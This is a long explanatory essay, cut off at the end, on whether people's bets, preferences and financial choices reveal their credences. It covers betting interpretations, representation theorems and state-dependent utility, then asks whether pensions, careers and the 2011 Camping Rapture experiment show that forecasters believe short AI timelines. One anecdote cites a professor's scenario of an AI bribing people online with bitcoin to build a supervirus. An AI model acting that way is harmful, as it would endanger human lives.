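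Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) explain in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* that the more plausible version of the betting interpretation concerns the bets someone is disposed to make, so she need not have made any. They add that de Finetti wavered over whether a credence is a betting rate or something that betting rates measure. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey preferred to talk of measurement. He thought that betting rates measure credences only under certain conditions, just as a thermometer works only over a certain range of temperatures. If credences are betting rates, someone who hates gambling and refuses all bets has no credences. On Jeffrey's view, she may still have credences, but betting rates can't measure them.

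The betting interpretation also offers a reason for credences to obey the laws of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to arrival by the end of 2030, 20% to arrival between 2031 and 2040, and 50% to arrival by the end of 2040. Betting at these rates, she would buy tickets that pay $1 on the two shorter periods for 40 cents and 20 cents, and sell a ticket that pays $1 on the whole period for 50 cents. The tickets she bought pay what she owes on the one she sold, so she loses 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. It shows that her three numbers conflict, but can't show whether she believes any of them.

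### Money is not utility

Few people value bets by their expected payoff in money. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays the player £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 if on the second, £8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds £1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would give all they own to play. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli concluded that an extra pound matters less to people the more money they have. He suggested that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, in which case someone with £1,000 should pay at most £10.95 to play.

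If Daniel Bernoulli was right, dividing price by stake can give badly wrong answers. Take someone who has £1 to her name and a credence of one half that it will rain tomorrow. If she pays 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, she will end up with either £1.60 or 60p:

½ log 1.6 + ½ log 0.6 ≈ –0.02

Suppose someone has £1, her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, and she is 50% confident that an event will happen. She is offered a ticket for 50p that pays £1 if it does. Buying the ticket has an expected utility below 0, while keeping her £1 has a utility of log 1, which is 0, so she should decline. The most she should pay is about 38p, and by the same reasoning she should not sell such a ticket for less than about 62p. An observer who divided these prices by the £1 payout would put her credence at 38% when she buys and 62% when she sells.

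Betting behaviour can also overstate a person's credence. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone has £1.50 but needs £1.70 for the bus home, and would otherwise have to walk for 50 minutes in the rain. A stranger offers to take the £1.50 and pay £1.70 if a fair coin lands heads. Accepting is sensible, but dividing the price by the stake would put the person's credence in heads at 88% rather than 50%.

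These distortions nearly disappear when the stake is small compared with the bettor's wealth. If the same person had £1,000 instead of £1, they should pay almost exactly 50p for the ticket on rain. But Ramsey noticed that some people enjoy or dislike the excitement of betting, which can easily decide whether they bet when little money is at stake. And the choices that critics usually hold against forecasters, about houses, pensions and careers, involve stakes that are not small compared with most people's wealth.

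### When a bet changes the belief

Offering someone a bet may change the credence the bet is meant to measure. Ramsey compared this to testing an electric field by putting a charge into it, which disturbs the field. Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this interference and think it is a more basic problem for the betting interpretation than people's dislike of gambling.

Sometimes the bet affects the outcome. I may be confident that I will fall asleep tonight, but if I had money on it, I might lie awake trying. At other times, the offer is evidence about the outcome. Suppose a hedge fund with contacts inside the AI companies offers to sell the forecaster the $100 ticket for $40. At a credence of 50% this looks like a bargain, but she wonders why the fund wants to sell, and her credence falls to 35%. If the fund had instead offered to buy the ticket from her for $60, she would have suspected that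 it had heard of a breakthrough, and her credence would have risen to 65%. She would turn down either offer, and there may be no price at which she would both buy and sell.

Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb reply that cases like this are not a problem, because her credence after the offer guides her behaviour, and it matches her betting. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that we wanted to know her credence before the offer. They also describe a bookie who makes people agree to a bet before he tells them which side they will be on. Since nobody can tell which side he favours, his offer doesn't change anyone's credence. But they would be unwise to accept at odds that match their credence, because he may know more than they do and choose his side accordingly.

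When an agent controls the outcome, a bet can have too many fair prices. Suppose the head of an AI company thinks it 30% likely that he will announce "AGI" this year. If someone offers him a $900,000 ticket that pays $1 million if he does, he may well buy it, make the announcement and keep the $100,000. He would not change his plans for a $9 ticket that pays $10, though the ratio of price to payout is the same. Wolfgang Spohn argued that when someone is deliberating over an action, whether they accept a bet on it depends on the size of the gain, not on the odds. Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that this argument applies to all our future actions, about which we surely do have credences.

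They therefore replace the simple formula with a more complicated one. Roughly, someone should accept a bet on A if and only if

C / S ≤ P(A would be true if she made the bet | she has the opportunity to make it)

The vertical bar means "on the supposition that". The right-hand side equals her ordinary credence in A when betting would not affect A and the opportunity to bet gives no evidence about A.

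The formula leaves out one possible influence on her choice, the evidence that accepting the bet would provide. Suppose she is confident that she is not a gambler, and someone offers her a bet on that. Accepting would be some evidence that she is a gambler. Evidential decision theorists think she should take this into account. Causal decision theorists, whose view the formula reflects, disagree because a single bet would not make her a gambler.

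A defender of betting rates could say that the forecaster is disposed to bet at 50% but loses that disposition whenever someone offers her a bet, just as a wire may be disposed to conduct electricity even though a circuit-breaker would cut it off the moment a conductor touched it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this reply attractive but doubt that it works, since an offer could in principle be evidence about any proposition. If offers generally interfere with the disposition, it is no longer clear that it exists. Another defender proposed measuring her credence by the bets that her double in another possible world would make about our world. The double's bets could not affect what happens here, but an offer might still be informative. Rabinowicz and Eriksson also object that we would know which imaginary bets to consider only because we already understood what her credence was.

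Informed sellers are mainly a problem for actual bets on AI, and matter less for most of the choices that critics point to. Nobody with inside knowledge of AI prompted the forecaster's decision to keep paying into her pension, and that decision won't affect when transformative AI arrives.

### Measuring beliefs and wants together

Ramsey also avoided the problem with money by using a person's preferences to measure first her utilities and then her credences.

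Ramsey starts with an event that a person thinks as likely as not and does not care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose she would rather have $1,000 than nothing, but doesn't mind whether she wins it on heads or on tails. Then she must think heads and tails equally likely, or she would choose the likelier side. This shows that her credence in heads is one half, without assuming anything about how much $1,000 is worth to her.

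Next, we can use the coin to measure her utilities. Suppose she is indifferent between $400 for certain and a coin toss that pays $1,000 or nothing. If we give $0 a utility of 0 and $1,000 a utility of 1, then $400 must have a utility of 0.5. More comparisons of this kind would fill in the rest of the scale.

Finally, suppose she is also indifferent between $400 for certain and a ticket that pays $1,000 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030. If her credence in that is p, then

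p × 1 + (1 – p) × 0 = 0.5

so her credence is 50%. Dividing price by stake would have given 40%. More generally, if someone is indifferent between getting b for certain and getting a if the event happens and c if it does not, her credence in the event is

p = (u(b) – u(c)) / (u(a) – u(c))

where u is her utility for each outcome.

In 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage used a simpler kind of comparison. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* explains that de Finetti and Savage took being more confident of X than of Y to be, roughly, preferring a dollar bet on X to a dollar bet on Y. Both bets have the same prize, so how much she wants it shouldn't matter, provided she does want it. Comparisons with a lottery can then turn this ordering into probabilities. Suppose she would rather bet on transformative AI arriving by the end of 2030 than on 49 tickets out of 100, but would rather bet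 on 51 tickets than on the AI, with a $100 prize in each case. Her credence is then about 50%.

Ramsey and Savage both proved representation theorems. A typical one lists constraints on a person's preferences, such as that if she prefers a to b and b to c, she also prefers a to c. If her preferences satisfy all these constraints, there is exactly one set of probabilities, and one set of utilities apart from the choice of scale, on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

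Real people may not satisfy the constraints. Konek says that he has no opinion on whether copper is more likely to be above £2 a pound in 2025 than nickel is to be above £3, which is different from being equally confident of both. A forecaster might similarly prefer the AI ticket to 20 lottery numbers, and 70 numbers to the AI ticket, but have no preference in between. Her choices would fit any credence from 20% to 70%. If she told an interviewer "50%", her answer would be consistent with her preferences but more precise than they support.

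### What the theorems prove

*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* criticizes decision theorists for rarely distinguishing the problem of measuring someone's beliefs and desires from the problem of justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like. A representation theorem has an obvious gap as a method of measurement, because it proves that we can describe someone as maximizing expected utility with certain probabilities, not that those probabilities are her actual degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, remark that we could describe a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one.

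In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until someone hits him on the head. He wakes up with the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences between actions do not change. He is now confident that one plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants that outcome, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Since the theorem uses only his preferences, it assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, though they no longer describe his mind.

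The theorem doesn't establish that nobody's preferences could differ this much from what their beliefs and desires support, so anyone who objects that such a case is impossible is making a further assumption. Meacham and Weisberg argue that if this assumption is a claim about how people's minds work, there is a lot of evidence against it. People give in to temptation, and their emotions interfere with their choices. For example, someone may know that cockroaches are harmless and still leave the room rather than brush one off her desk. If the assumption is not meant to be empirical, they argue, the resulting account of credence is uninteresting.

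The forecaster's case may be similar to the cockroach example. Suppose she has meant to review her pension for three years but keeps putting it off. An observer who infers her credence about AI from her pension will arrive at a lower number than if she had reviewed it, though she may have been equally confident in both cases.

In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda argues that, unless we take expected utility theory for granted, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. On a scale from 1 for certainly false to 10 for certainly true, someone we would otherwise describe as 50% confident of transformative AI by the end of 2030 has a degree of belief of 5.5 that it will arrive by then and 5.5 that it won't. These add up to 11, more than the 10 for certainty. But if she subtracts 1 from each number and divides the result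 by 9 before weighing her options, she will make the same choices as she would with 50% confidence.

This example looks like a change of units, as from kilograms to pounds. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a later reply to Zynda, discusses how to tell whether two such descriptions are equivalent or describe different psychologies. Even if the 1-to-10 scale is mere notation, these theorems don't show that a probability constructed from someone's preferences has to be her degree of belief, as Easwaran (2014) points out in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*.

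Konek describes a case in which we could learn nothing about people's credences from their preferences. Two people have reached nirvana and are indifferent between every prospect and the status quo. One could still think transformative AI much more likely than the other does. Konek attributes to Jeffrey and James Joyce the view that judgments of confidence help explain our preferences but do not reduce to them.

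### When a dollar is worth less if the event happens

Suppose the forecaster does maximize expected utility, has no feelings about gambling, and bets small enough sums that she values each extra dollar equally. Her bets may still not reveal her credence if money would be worth more or less to her after transformative AI. This is a case of state-dependent utility, in which the value of the reward depends on whether the event happens.

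Say that her credence in arrival by the end of 2030 is one half, and that a dollar would be worth half as much to her if it arrives. Someone offers her a $3 ticket for $1. If the AI arrives, she gains $2, which is worth as much to her as $1 would be otherwise. If it does not, she loses $1. Her expected utility is

½ × (½ × 2) – ½ × 1 = 0

so $1 is the most she should pay. She bets at one third while believing one half.

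Let k be the value to her of a dollar if the event happens, divided by its value if the event does not happen. Her highest price C for a ticket with prize S then satisfies

C / (S – C) = k × p / (1 – p)

The left side gives the odds at which she bets, and the fraction p / (1 – p) gives the odds that match her credence. Someone who sees only the bet can't separate k from p. All these people would pay up to a third of the prize:

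| Value of a dollar if the AI arrives, compared with if it does not | Credence in arrival |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 20% |
| The same | 33% |
| Half as much | 50% |
| One tenth as much | 83% |

The forecaster's 50% credence would fit her apparently acting on 5% if k were 1/19, meaning that a dollar after transformative AI is worth about as much to her as five cents without it. Some people would find that plausible, because they expect to be dead or expect everything they want to be nearly free. Others expect to lose their salaries while still having to pay rent, so they would value a dollar more if the AI arrives, and their credences would be lower than their bets suggest.

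Savage's comparisons have the same problem. For the forecaster with a credence of one half and a k of one half, if a dollar is worth 1 without the AI, then $100 on the AI is worth ½ × ½ × 100, or 25. A lottery ticket with 40 numbers out of 100 can pay out with or without the AI, so its dollars are worth 0.75 each on average, and the ticket is worth 0.4 × 0.75 × 100, or 30. She prefers the lottery ticket, though she is more confident of the AI than of winning the lottery.

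A representation theorem doesn't rule this out. It proves that only one set of probabilities fits if utilities don't depend on the state. Under that restriction, the theorem assigns the forecaster a credence of one third, which is not hers. Meacham and Weisberg add in a footnote that standard theorems therefore can't correctly represent agents with state-dependent utilities, and that people are arguably such agents.

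### Lewis and reasonable wants

If several combinations of belief and desire fit someone's choices equally well, we need another reason to prefer one of them. David Lewis proposed one in his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation". He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and have to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Like Davidson, Lewis thought we should look for the interpretation that makes the best sense of Karl as a whole.

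Lewis required Karl's beliefs and desires to make his behaviour reasonable by the standards of decision theory. Karl should also believe roughly what his evidence supports and want roughly what a life like his would lead a person to want, though we should allow for mistakes he was likely to make. What he says should normally express what he believes.

This gives us a way to choose between rows of the table. If the forecaster has small children and no savings, lives on her salary and expects AI to take her job, it would be strange to suppose that money would be worth a tenth as much to her after AI arrives. That supposition is more plausible if she has said for years that she expects either death or abundance. Her stated credence of 50% also counts in favour of the row with 50% in it.

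Lewis's approach is harder to apply when people disagree about what the evidence supports. Someone who agrees with Todd that almost everyone underestimated AI progress will find 50% a reasonable credence for her and look for an unusual desire to explain her pension. Someone who agrees with Naam that the forecasts have outrun the evidence may find 5% more reasonable and conclude from her pension that this is what she really thinks. Both interpreters would be assuming that she shares their view of AI. Lewis's allowance for mistakes helps a little. The interpreter should consider what someone who had read the same things and worked with the same people would probably believe, even if the interpreter thinks those people are all wrong.

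### Credence as a primitive concept

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek considered de Finetti's identification of credences with betting behaviour, Jeffrey's view that betting measures them, and attempts by Ramsey, Lewis and others to analyse credences through preferences and the role credences play in decisions. They concluded that none of these accounts succeeds. They recommended treating "degree of belief" as a primitive concept, using it as a basis for our best theory of rational belief and decision without defining it in simpler terms.

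Even if credence is primitive and no definition connects it to choice, a forecaster's choices can still be evidence of what she believes. We can have evidence about something without being able to define it. People judged which of two stones was heavier long before anyone had a theory of mass. A person who believes 50%, wants certain things and chooses sensibly will do some things and not others. If the forecaster says 50% but acts as if it were 5%, then either she doesn't believe 50%, or she wants something else, or she isn't choosing sensibly. Critics need to consider the last two possibilities before they conclude that she doesn't believe 50%.

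Critics who accuse people of failing to act on what they believe must assume that a credence is something other than the probability a person acts on. If the two were the same, nobody could fail to act on their credence.

In a later paper, Rabinowicz and Eriksson suggest a more definite standard. They think it would be promising but difficult to define beliefs by their two functions, tracking the truth and guiding behaviour. A person's credence would then have to respond to evidence as well as influence her choices. They add that beliefs also affect our emotions, conclusions and desires, and even how well we perform. For example, a learner who is confident of passing a driving test stays calm and drives better because of it. These effects are close to Schwitzgebel's list of dispositions, except that they come in degrees. So even if her pension fits a credence of 5%, what frightens her, or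 how she revises her other forecasts when news arrives, may be evidence for 50%.

### What choices can establish

A single choice can put a limit on someone's credence if the observer can defend an assumption about k, the value to that person of a dollar if transformative AI arrives, relative to its value otherwise. Suppose the forecaster turns down a $20 ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030. If she is choosing sensibly, k × p / (1 – p) is at most one quarter, where p is her credence that it will arrive by then. If k is at least one half, her credence is at most one third, which contradicts her stated 50%. If k might be as low as one quarter, her credence could be 50%.

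Even this limit depends on other assumptions. The sum must be small compared with her wealth, and she must not dislike gambling or suspect that the seller knows more than she does. She must also have thought about the offer, rather than ignoring it or putting it off. A critic who infers a credence from her pension or her mortgage has to make similar assumptions about much larger sums.

Changes in her choices can be informative with fewer assumptions. Suppose that in August she would pay up to 33 cents for a $1 ticket, and in November, after METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, she would pay up to 50 cents. Her betting odds have doubled, from 1:2 to 1:1. If her wants are the same as before, k cancels out, and the odds that match her credence must also have doubled. She might have gone from 50% to 67%, or from 20% to 33%. We can't tell which from the bets, but if she publicly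 said 50% in both months, her choices reflected a change in her credence that her statements did not. This is why some tests don't require knowledge of what an agent wants.

An observer can also see which of two similar events she prefers to bet on. Suppose she can choose between a ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives in 2028 and one that pays $100 if it arrives in 2029, each paid a month after the arrival. The value of money after transformative AI, her wealth and her feelings about gambling should affect both tickets about equally. If she says 2028 is the most likely year but chooses the 2029 ticket, those factors can't easily explain the mismatch.

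## What a short timeline should change in a person's life

Critics can rarely watch a forecaster choose between two such tickets, so they look at how she lives. *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026), a blog post from March, argues that people who expect AI to make humans obsolete or kill them within a few years are living just as they did five, ten or twenty years ago. The most common example is retirement saving. Someone who expects to be either dead or very rich by 2040 seems to have no use for a pension. Elon Musk, who expects to be in a world of riches, said on a podcast in January not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "It won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, 2026).

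Paying into a pension conflicts with a short timeline only if a person who held that timeline would not do it. A critic can work out, at least roughly, whether such a person would do it before looking at anyone's finances.

### When saving beats spending

Suppose the 35-year-old forecaster plans to retire at the end of 2058, when she will be 67, and has a spare dollar that she can either spend now or save until then. Let G be the number of dollars it will have grown to, after inflation. Let p be the chance that she will be able to use the money at 67 and will need it. If a dollar is worth as much to her then as now, and she doesn't mind waiting, saving has the higher expected utility when

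p × G > 1

At a return of 5% a year above inflation, a dollar grows to about $4.80 over 32 years, so she should save it if p is above 1/4.8, or about 0.21. Many employers also contribute. If hers matches each dollar she pays in, G is about 9.5 and p only has to be above 0.105. She could think her pension will very likely be worthless and still be right to pay into it.

Her p depends on how transformative AI would affect the value of savings. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it won't arrive by the end of 2058. If savings are useless in every future where it does, p is 0.10. If they stay useful in half of those futures, p is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90, or 0.55.

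| Futures with AI in which she can use and needs her savings | p | p × G, no match | p × G, full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Half | 0.55 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| All | 1.00 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

In the top row, she should spend the dollar if her employer adds nothing, and is nearly indifferent if her employer matches it. In the other rows, she should save it. Without a match, she breaks even if money stays useful in about one in eight of the futures with AI. A critic who says she shouldn't be saving must therefore assume she thinks the share is lower, which "50% by 2030" does not imply.

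Now suppose she privately gives only 5% to arrival by 2030 and 40% by 2058. Her p would be 0.60 if AI's arrival made savings useless and 0.80 if money stayed useful in half the cases where AI arrives, so she should save either way. If she expects money to stay useful in half those cases, we should expect her to have a pension whether she believes her stated forecast or the private one, so her having a pension is almost no evidence of which she believes.

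The rule is sensitive to the return she expects. At 3% instead of 5%, G is only about 2.6, so without a match p has to be above 0.39. Impatience also raises the threshold.

It also applies only to the next dollar she saves, not to her total saving. The less she has put aside, the more each extra dollar would matter to her in retirement. In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, David Denkenberger proposes a rule for the total. You estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you retire, and save that fraction of what you would save in a normal world. The forecaster would save a tenth of the usual amount. Denkenberger says his early calculations suggested saving somewhat more than this, and a simple model gives a similar result. If her utility grows with the logarithm of what she spends, she would save 15% of her income in a normal world, and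 she has a one in ten chance of needing the money, she should save about 1.7%, compared with 1.5% under his rule.

### What the money will be worth to her

The threshold holds only if a dollar is worth the same to her at 67 as at 35. People who agree that AI is coming soon disagree sharply about this, so the problem of state-dependent utility arises again.

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* is by a researcher who gives AGI more than a 50% chance of arriving before 2030. He tells readers in their thirties or younger that they will usually do better to spend a dollar today than after 2050, and that they should take the family trip to Italy now. By then, he argues, they may be dead if AI goes badly, or so much richer if it goes well that the dollar will hardly matter. In the comments, he accepted that an investment likely to grow a thousandfold by 2040 would be an exception, but thought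 that people usually don't have one. A reader replied that little they could buy in 2026 would improve their life. They wanted never to have to work again, so putting a dollar toward living on their investments was worth more to them than most things they could buy with it.

Others argue that a short timeline is a reason to save more. *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) recommends large savings as a buffer against a collapse in wages. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) explains how such a collapse might happen, although wages have risen alongside past automation. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* assumes that most human work no longer has any real market value. People would then have to live on what they owned or on what others gave them.

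Suppose the forecaster expects to lose her salary in half of the futures with AI, and would value a dollar three times as much there as she does now. In the other half, savings are useless. The expected value to her of a usable dollar at 67 is then

0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.45 × 0 = 1.45

compared with 1 for someone who expects no AI at all. She has more reason to save than her neighbour who has never heard of AI timelines.

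*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives a different reason to save more. In its economic model, a household's wealth determines its share of the work that AI does in future, so each household saves more to get a bigger share. Because they all do this, none of them ends up with a bigger share. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that households are actually saving more for this reason, but it does show that we can't assume belief in short timelines will make people save less.

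Savings can also be useful well before retirement. *Rational retirement plans*, a forum post, argued that money put away for twenty years or more would return almost nothing, because superintelligence would probably arrive first. Readers replied that people could use the money sooner, to leave a job for a few years and work on AI safety, or to take time to think after losing a job to automation. One of them added that turning down an employer's match amounts to a pay cut.

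Jeff Kaufman's *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) explains that US retirement accounts are less restrictive than they seem. With the type he recommends, savers can usually withdraw their own contributions without tax or penalty by first moving them to another account, and after five years there are ways to take out the gains. The law also protects much of the money if the saver goes bankrupt. So someone who plans to use the account in 2032 may make the same payments as someone who plans to use it in 2058.

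### The professor who said 99%

The psychologist Paul Bloom has described a festival panel at which a computer science professor gave a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct within about ten years. The professor was funny about it, and explained how an AI might use bitcoin to bribe people online into making a supervirus. When Bloom asked him afterwards whether he saved for retirement or for his children's education, he avoided the questions. Bloom acknowledged that it was none of his business, but he would have bet that the professor didn't want to admit that his views had no effect on how he lived.

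So Bloom did not find out whether the professor saves. If he does, his saving is much harder to reconcile with his claim than the forecaster's pension is with hers. Even if he would need his pension in every future in which humanity survives, p is at most 0.01, so G would have to be above 100. At 5% a year, that takes 94 years, or about 80 with a full match. He can't appeal to falling wages or the price of land after AI, because he would be dead in the other 99% of cases.

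The same arithmetic shows why a lower credence is much harder to test. Over 32 years at 5%, saving without a match makes sense until the chance of extinction before retirement passes about 79%, and with a full match until it passes about 90%. So the professor should have a pension even if he believes the chance is 60%. If he is paying into one, that is evidence against his stated 99%, but it doesn't show how much lower his real credence is, which could still be an alarming 60%.

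Some people defend saving even at very high credences by saying that you should plan for the futures in which your plans matter. This argument works when there is little time to do anything else with the money. If there is a 95% chance that the universe will vanish overnight, you may as well prepare for the other 5%. The argument is weaker for the professor, because he has about ten years in which he could enjoy the money.

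A young doctor in India used a more careful version of this argument in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a forum discussion. The doctor expected AGI either to fix everything or to kill everyone. Money would be useless in both cases, so the doctor made financial plans for a slower transition in which people lose their jobs and need money. Ignoring the futures where money is useless makes sense when choosing between two investments, since both would be worthless in them. But those futures matter when choosing between an investment and a holiday this year, because the holiday has its value whatever AI does later.

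An employer's match gives the professor a better excuse. If he contributes a dollar, his employer adds another, and he withdraws both in three years with a 10% penalty, he has $1.80 before income tax. As long as he can keep the match and the plan lets him withdraw, he should take it even if he is certain he will be dead in ten years. A critic would need to know whether he was also contributing unmatched money that he couldn't withdraw until the 2040s.

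### What people say they have changed

Kaufman's records are unusually informative because they include his expectations as well as his spending. In early 2024 he thought that even people with short timelines should generally use retirement accounts, because the chance that they would want money in old age was still large enough to plan for. He also saw about a 10% chance that AI, war or some other major event would make everything weird within two years. By 2026, in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, he saw a 55% chance that the world would change substantially by 2028, mainly because of AI. He divided this into 10% for very bad futures, 10% for very good and 35% for strange, and told readers not to put much weight on the figures.

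He and his wife Julia had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on their savings to give 81%. He now thinks they should also stop paying into their retirement accounts, because he expects that money to improve their lives only if the world stays fairly normal, and he thinks the chance of that is getting small. They could also pay off their house and have about $1 million left, so an extra dollar at 67 would do less for them than for most families. Their habit of giving explains only the first 50%. He attributes the rise to 81% largely to AI.

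Some parts of his life have not changed. A reader asked whether he would consider moving somewhere like New Zealand or Australia to escape a pandemic. He said that Boston was the best place for him to work on preventing one, that moving would help in only a small fraction of the bad futures, and that he really likes living there. He is avoiding expensive house projects to keep his options open, though the family had recently spent $30,000 on solar panels.

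Another parent reported opting out of workplace pensions altogether. This parent and their wife both wanted a second child, but put the plan on hold indefinitely when their timelines shortened sharply in 2020. The parent was spending two thirds of their time in San Francisco for work while their wife and child lived in Boston, and said that with their thirty-year timelines from 2019, they would probably have been looking to settle in Boston.

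Most of the changes people report are smaller. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, someone whose timelines had shortened by about twenty years compared the change to a terminal diagnosis. They had gone into counselling, taken antidepressants, moved their career to AI, and limited their donations to existential risk work. They also threw more parties and spent more freely, but were still saving for retirement.

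The discussion the Indian doctor joined began with a question about what to do if transformative AI is twenty years away, so the replies are weaker evidence about people who expect it in three. A former enthusiast for early retirement had started spending more. A particle physicist was moving into AI alignment, partly because they did not want to die. The doctor hoped to become a citizen of a rich country within seven years, before AI devalued the cheap labour that India's economy depends on, and planned to avoid specialist training that would take more than ten. Another person thought their life had probably changed less than it should have. They were more anxious and were planning a trip to Thailand, but they still meant to save and retire early, because having the money made them feel better.

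Nobody checked these reports, and people who have changed their lives are probably more likely to answer a question about it. The reports are still enough to refute the complaint that nobody who expects AI soon has changed how they live, but we can't use them to estimate how many people have.

### Which of these acts are evidence

An act is diagnostic if a person would be likely to do it if they held the credence they state, and unlikely to do it if they did not. The difficulty of an act is only a rough guide to whether it is diagnostic, since people who don't hold that credence may make the same large sacrifice for other reasons.

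| Act | Who else would do it | Value as evidence of a short timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a matched pension, or putting off a wanted child, and citing AI | Few people | High |
| Giving away or spending most of one's savings | Very generous or very careless people | Fairly high, if it is a change |
| Moving to AI safety work | People with a credence of 10%, or who like the job | Moderate for concern about AI, low for a particular number |
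| Emigrating | People who want better pay or a safer country | Low |
| Travelling more, or having more parties | Almost anyone | Very low |
| Keeping a matched pension, a job and a house | Nearly everyone, including believers | Close to none |

Career changes rank lower as evidence of a high credence because they don't require one. The Point's *Dispatches from the present* describes a friend of the writer who dropped out of medical training to research AI and pandemics, and who put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at about 10%. If changing jobs can save even a few lives, 10% may be enough to justify it. A career in AI safety is good evidence that a person takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't show whether they put it at 10% or 50%. The evidence is stronger when the new job pays less than the old one. Kaufman left a big technology company for a non-profit,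 whereas some jobs in AI safety pay very well.

For other acts, we need to know whether the person expects AI to go well. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* advises against motorcycles, because anyone who survives until medicine is much more advanced may have far more than 45 years to lose. One person in the forum discussion had stopped worrying about long-term health, and went back to eating better only because junk food made them feel bad. Both choices fit a short timeline. Even the trip to Italy is ambiguous because, as Denkenberger points out, most things on a bucket list will be cheaper and easier later if AI goes well.

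Decisions about having children are harder still to interpret. The parent with the plans on hold was waiting because of AI. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* also suggests not rushing, but because fertility medicine will improve. The Indian doctor intended to have children, believing that a short life could be worth living. A reader of Zvi's *AI practical advice for the worried* thought a child might live for billions of years in utopia, but that the possibility of extreme suffering had to count too. Having a baby in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that someone doesn't believe in a short timeline. Putting off a child is good evidence that a couple does believe in one only when we know they wanted a child now and had no other reason to wait.

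Taking a drastic step can be strong evidence that someone holds their stated credence, even when not taking it is very weak evidence that they don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people who believe transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 would empty their pensions, compared with 0.5% of people who believe the chance is 5%. If a forecaster who says 50% empties her pension, the odds that she believes 50% rather than 5% rise by a factor of 20. If she leaves it alone, those odds fall by only about a tenth, because 90% of the first group and 99.5% of the second would do the same. Critics who point out that someone hasn't sold their house or moved to New Zealand are usually relying on this weaker evidence.

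The professor's inaction can count for much more. Suppose that nine in ten people who were 99% sure of extinction within ten years would have stopped putting unmatched money into accounts they couldn't touch until old age, while only one in ten of everyone else would have. If he is still doing it, the odds that he holds the 99% credence fall by a factor of nine. That estimate may be too harsh, because people who learn that they are dying reportedly change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical costs and moderate changes in giving and investment. If only half of those who were 99% sure would have stopped, the odds fall by less than half.

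## What happens when stated beliefs are tested against paid choices

Bloom could not look at the professor's bank statements, so he never learned whether the professor acted on his 99% credence. Economists who want to know what someone believes often set up the choice themselves. In incentivised elicitation, they offer people a choice involving money in which the better option depends on whether the person holds the belief. In May 2011, four economists tried this with people who said the world was about to end.

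### Five dollars now or $500 after the Rapture

Harold Camping, president of the American Christian broadcaster Family Radio, announced that God would take the saved up to heaven on 21 May 2011. Everyone else would suffer for five months until 21 October, when God would destroy the world. Camping arrived at 2011 by adding 7,000 years to 4990 BC, his date for Noah's flood. He chose 7,000 because God gives seven days' warning of the flood in Genesis, and another biblical passage says that a thousand years are like a day. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the date.

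Camping's followers expected to have no use for money after 21 May, whether they were in heaven or suffering on earth. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) based their experiment in *The Economics of Faith* on this expectation. On 8 and 15 May, they set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, and asked people leaving the study to choose between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks.

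Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls, marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. Anyone who preferred the $5 to all of them ticked a box. The researchers then tossed one coin or four, depending on the participant's randomly assigned group. If every toss came up heads, they drew a ball from a bag. If the participant had circled the amount on that ball, they got a cheque for it dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise, they got a $5 cheque they could cash immediately.

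This is a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which economists use because it rewards honest answers. Suppose a woman would rather wait four weeks for anything above $20 than take $5 now. If she circles only the amounts above $100 and the ball is marked $50, she gets $5 when she would have preferred the $50. If she circles $10 as well as the amounts above $20, she may have to wait four weeks for $10 when she would rather have had $5 now. The ball sets the size of the later payment, and her answer only determines whether she takes it, so she can't gain by exaggerating.

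People also prefer $5 now to $5 later for ordinary reasons, such as impatience or the bother of keeping a cheque. To measure the effect of such reasons, Augenblick's team made the same offer to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also believe that Christ's return is near, but hold that nobody can know the date. The final sample had 23 followers of Camping and 29 Adventists.

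The median Adventist was willing to wait for $7. Among Camping's followers, 22 of 23 preferred $5 now to any later amount up to $500, and the other would wait only for $200 or more. The researchers recorded a cutoff of $500 for anyone who refused every amount, so the followers' median was $500 and their average was $487.

### From a cutoff to a credence

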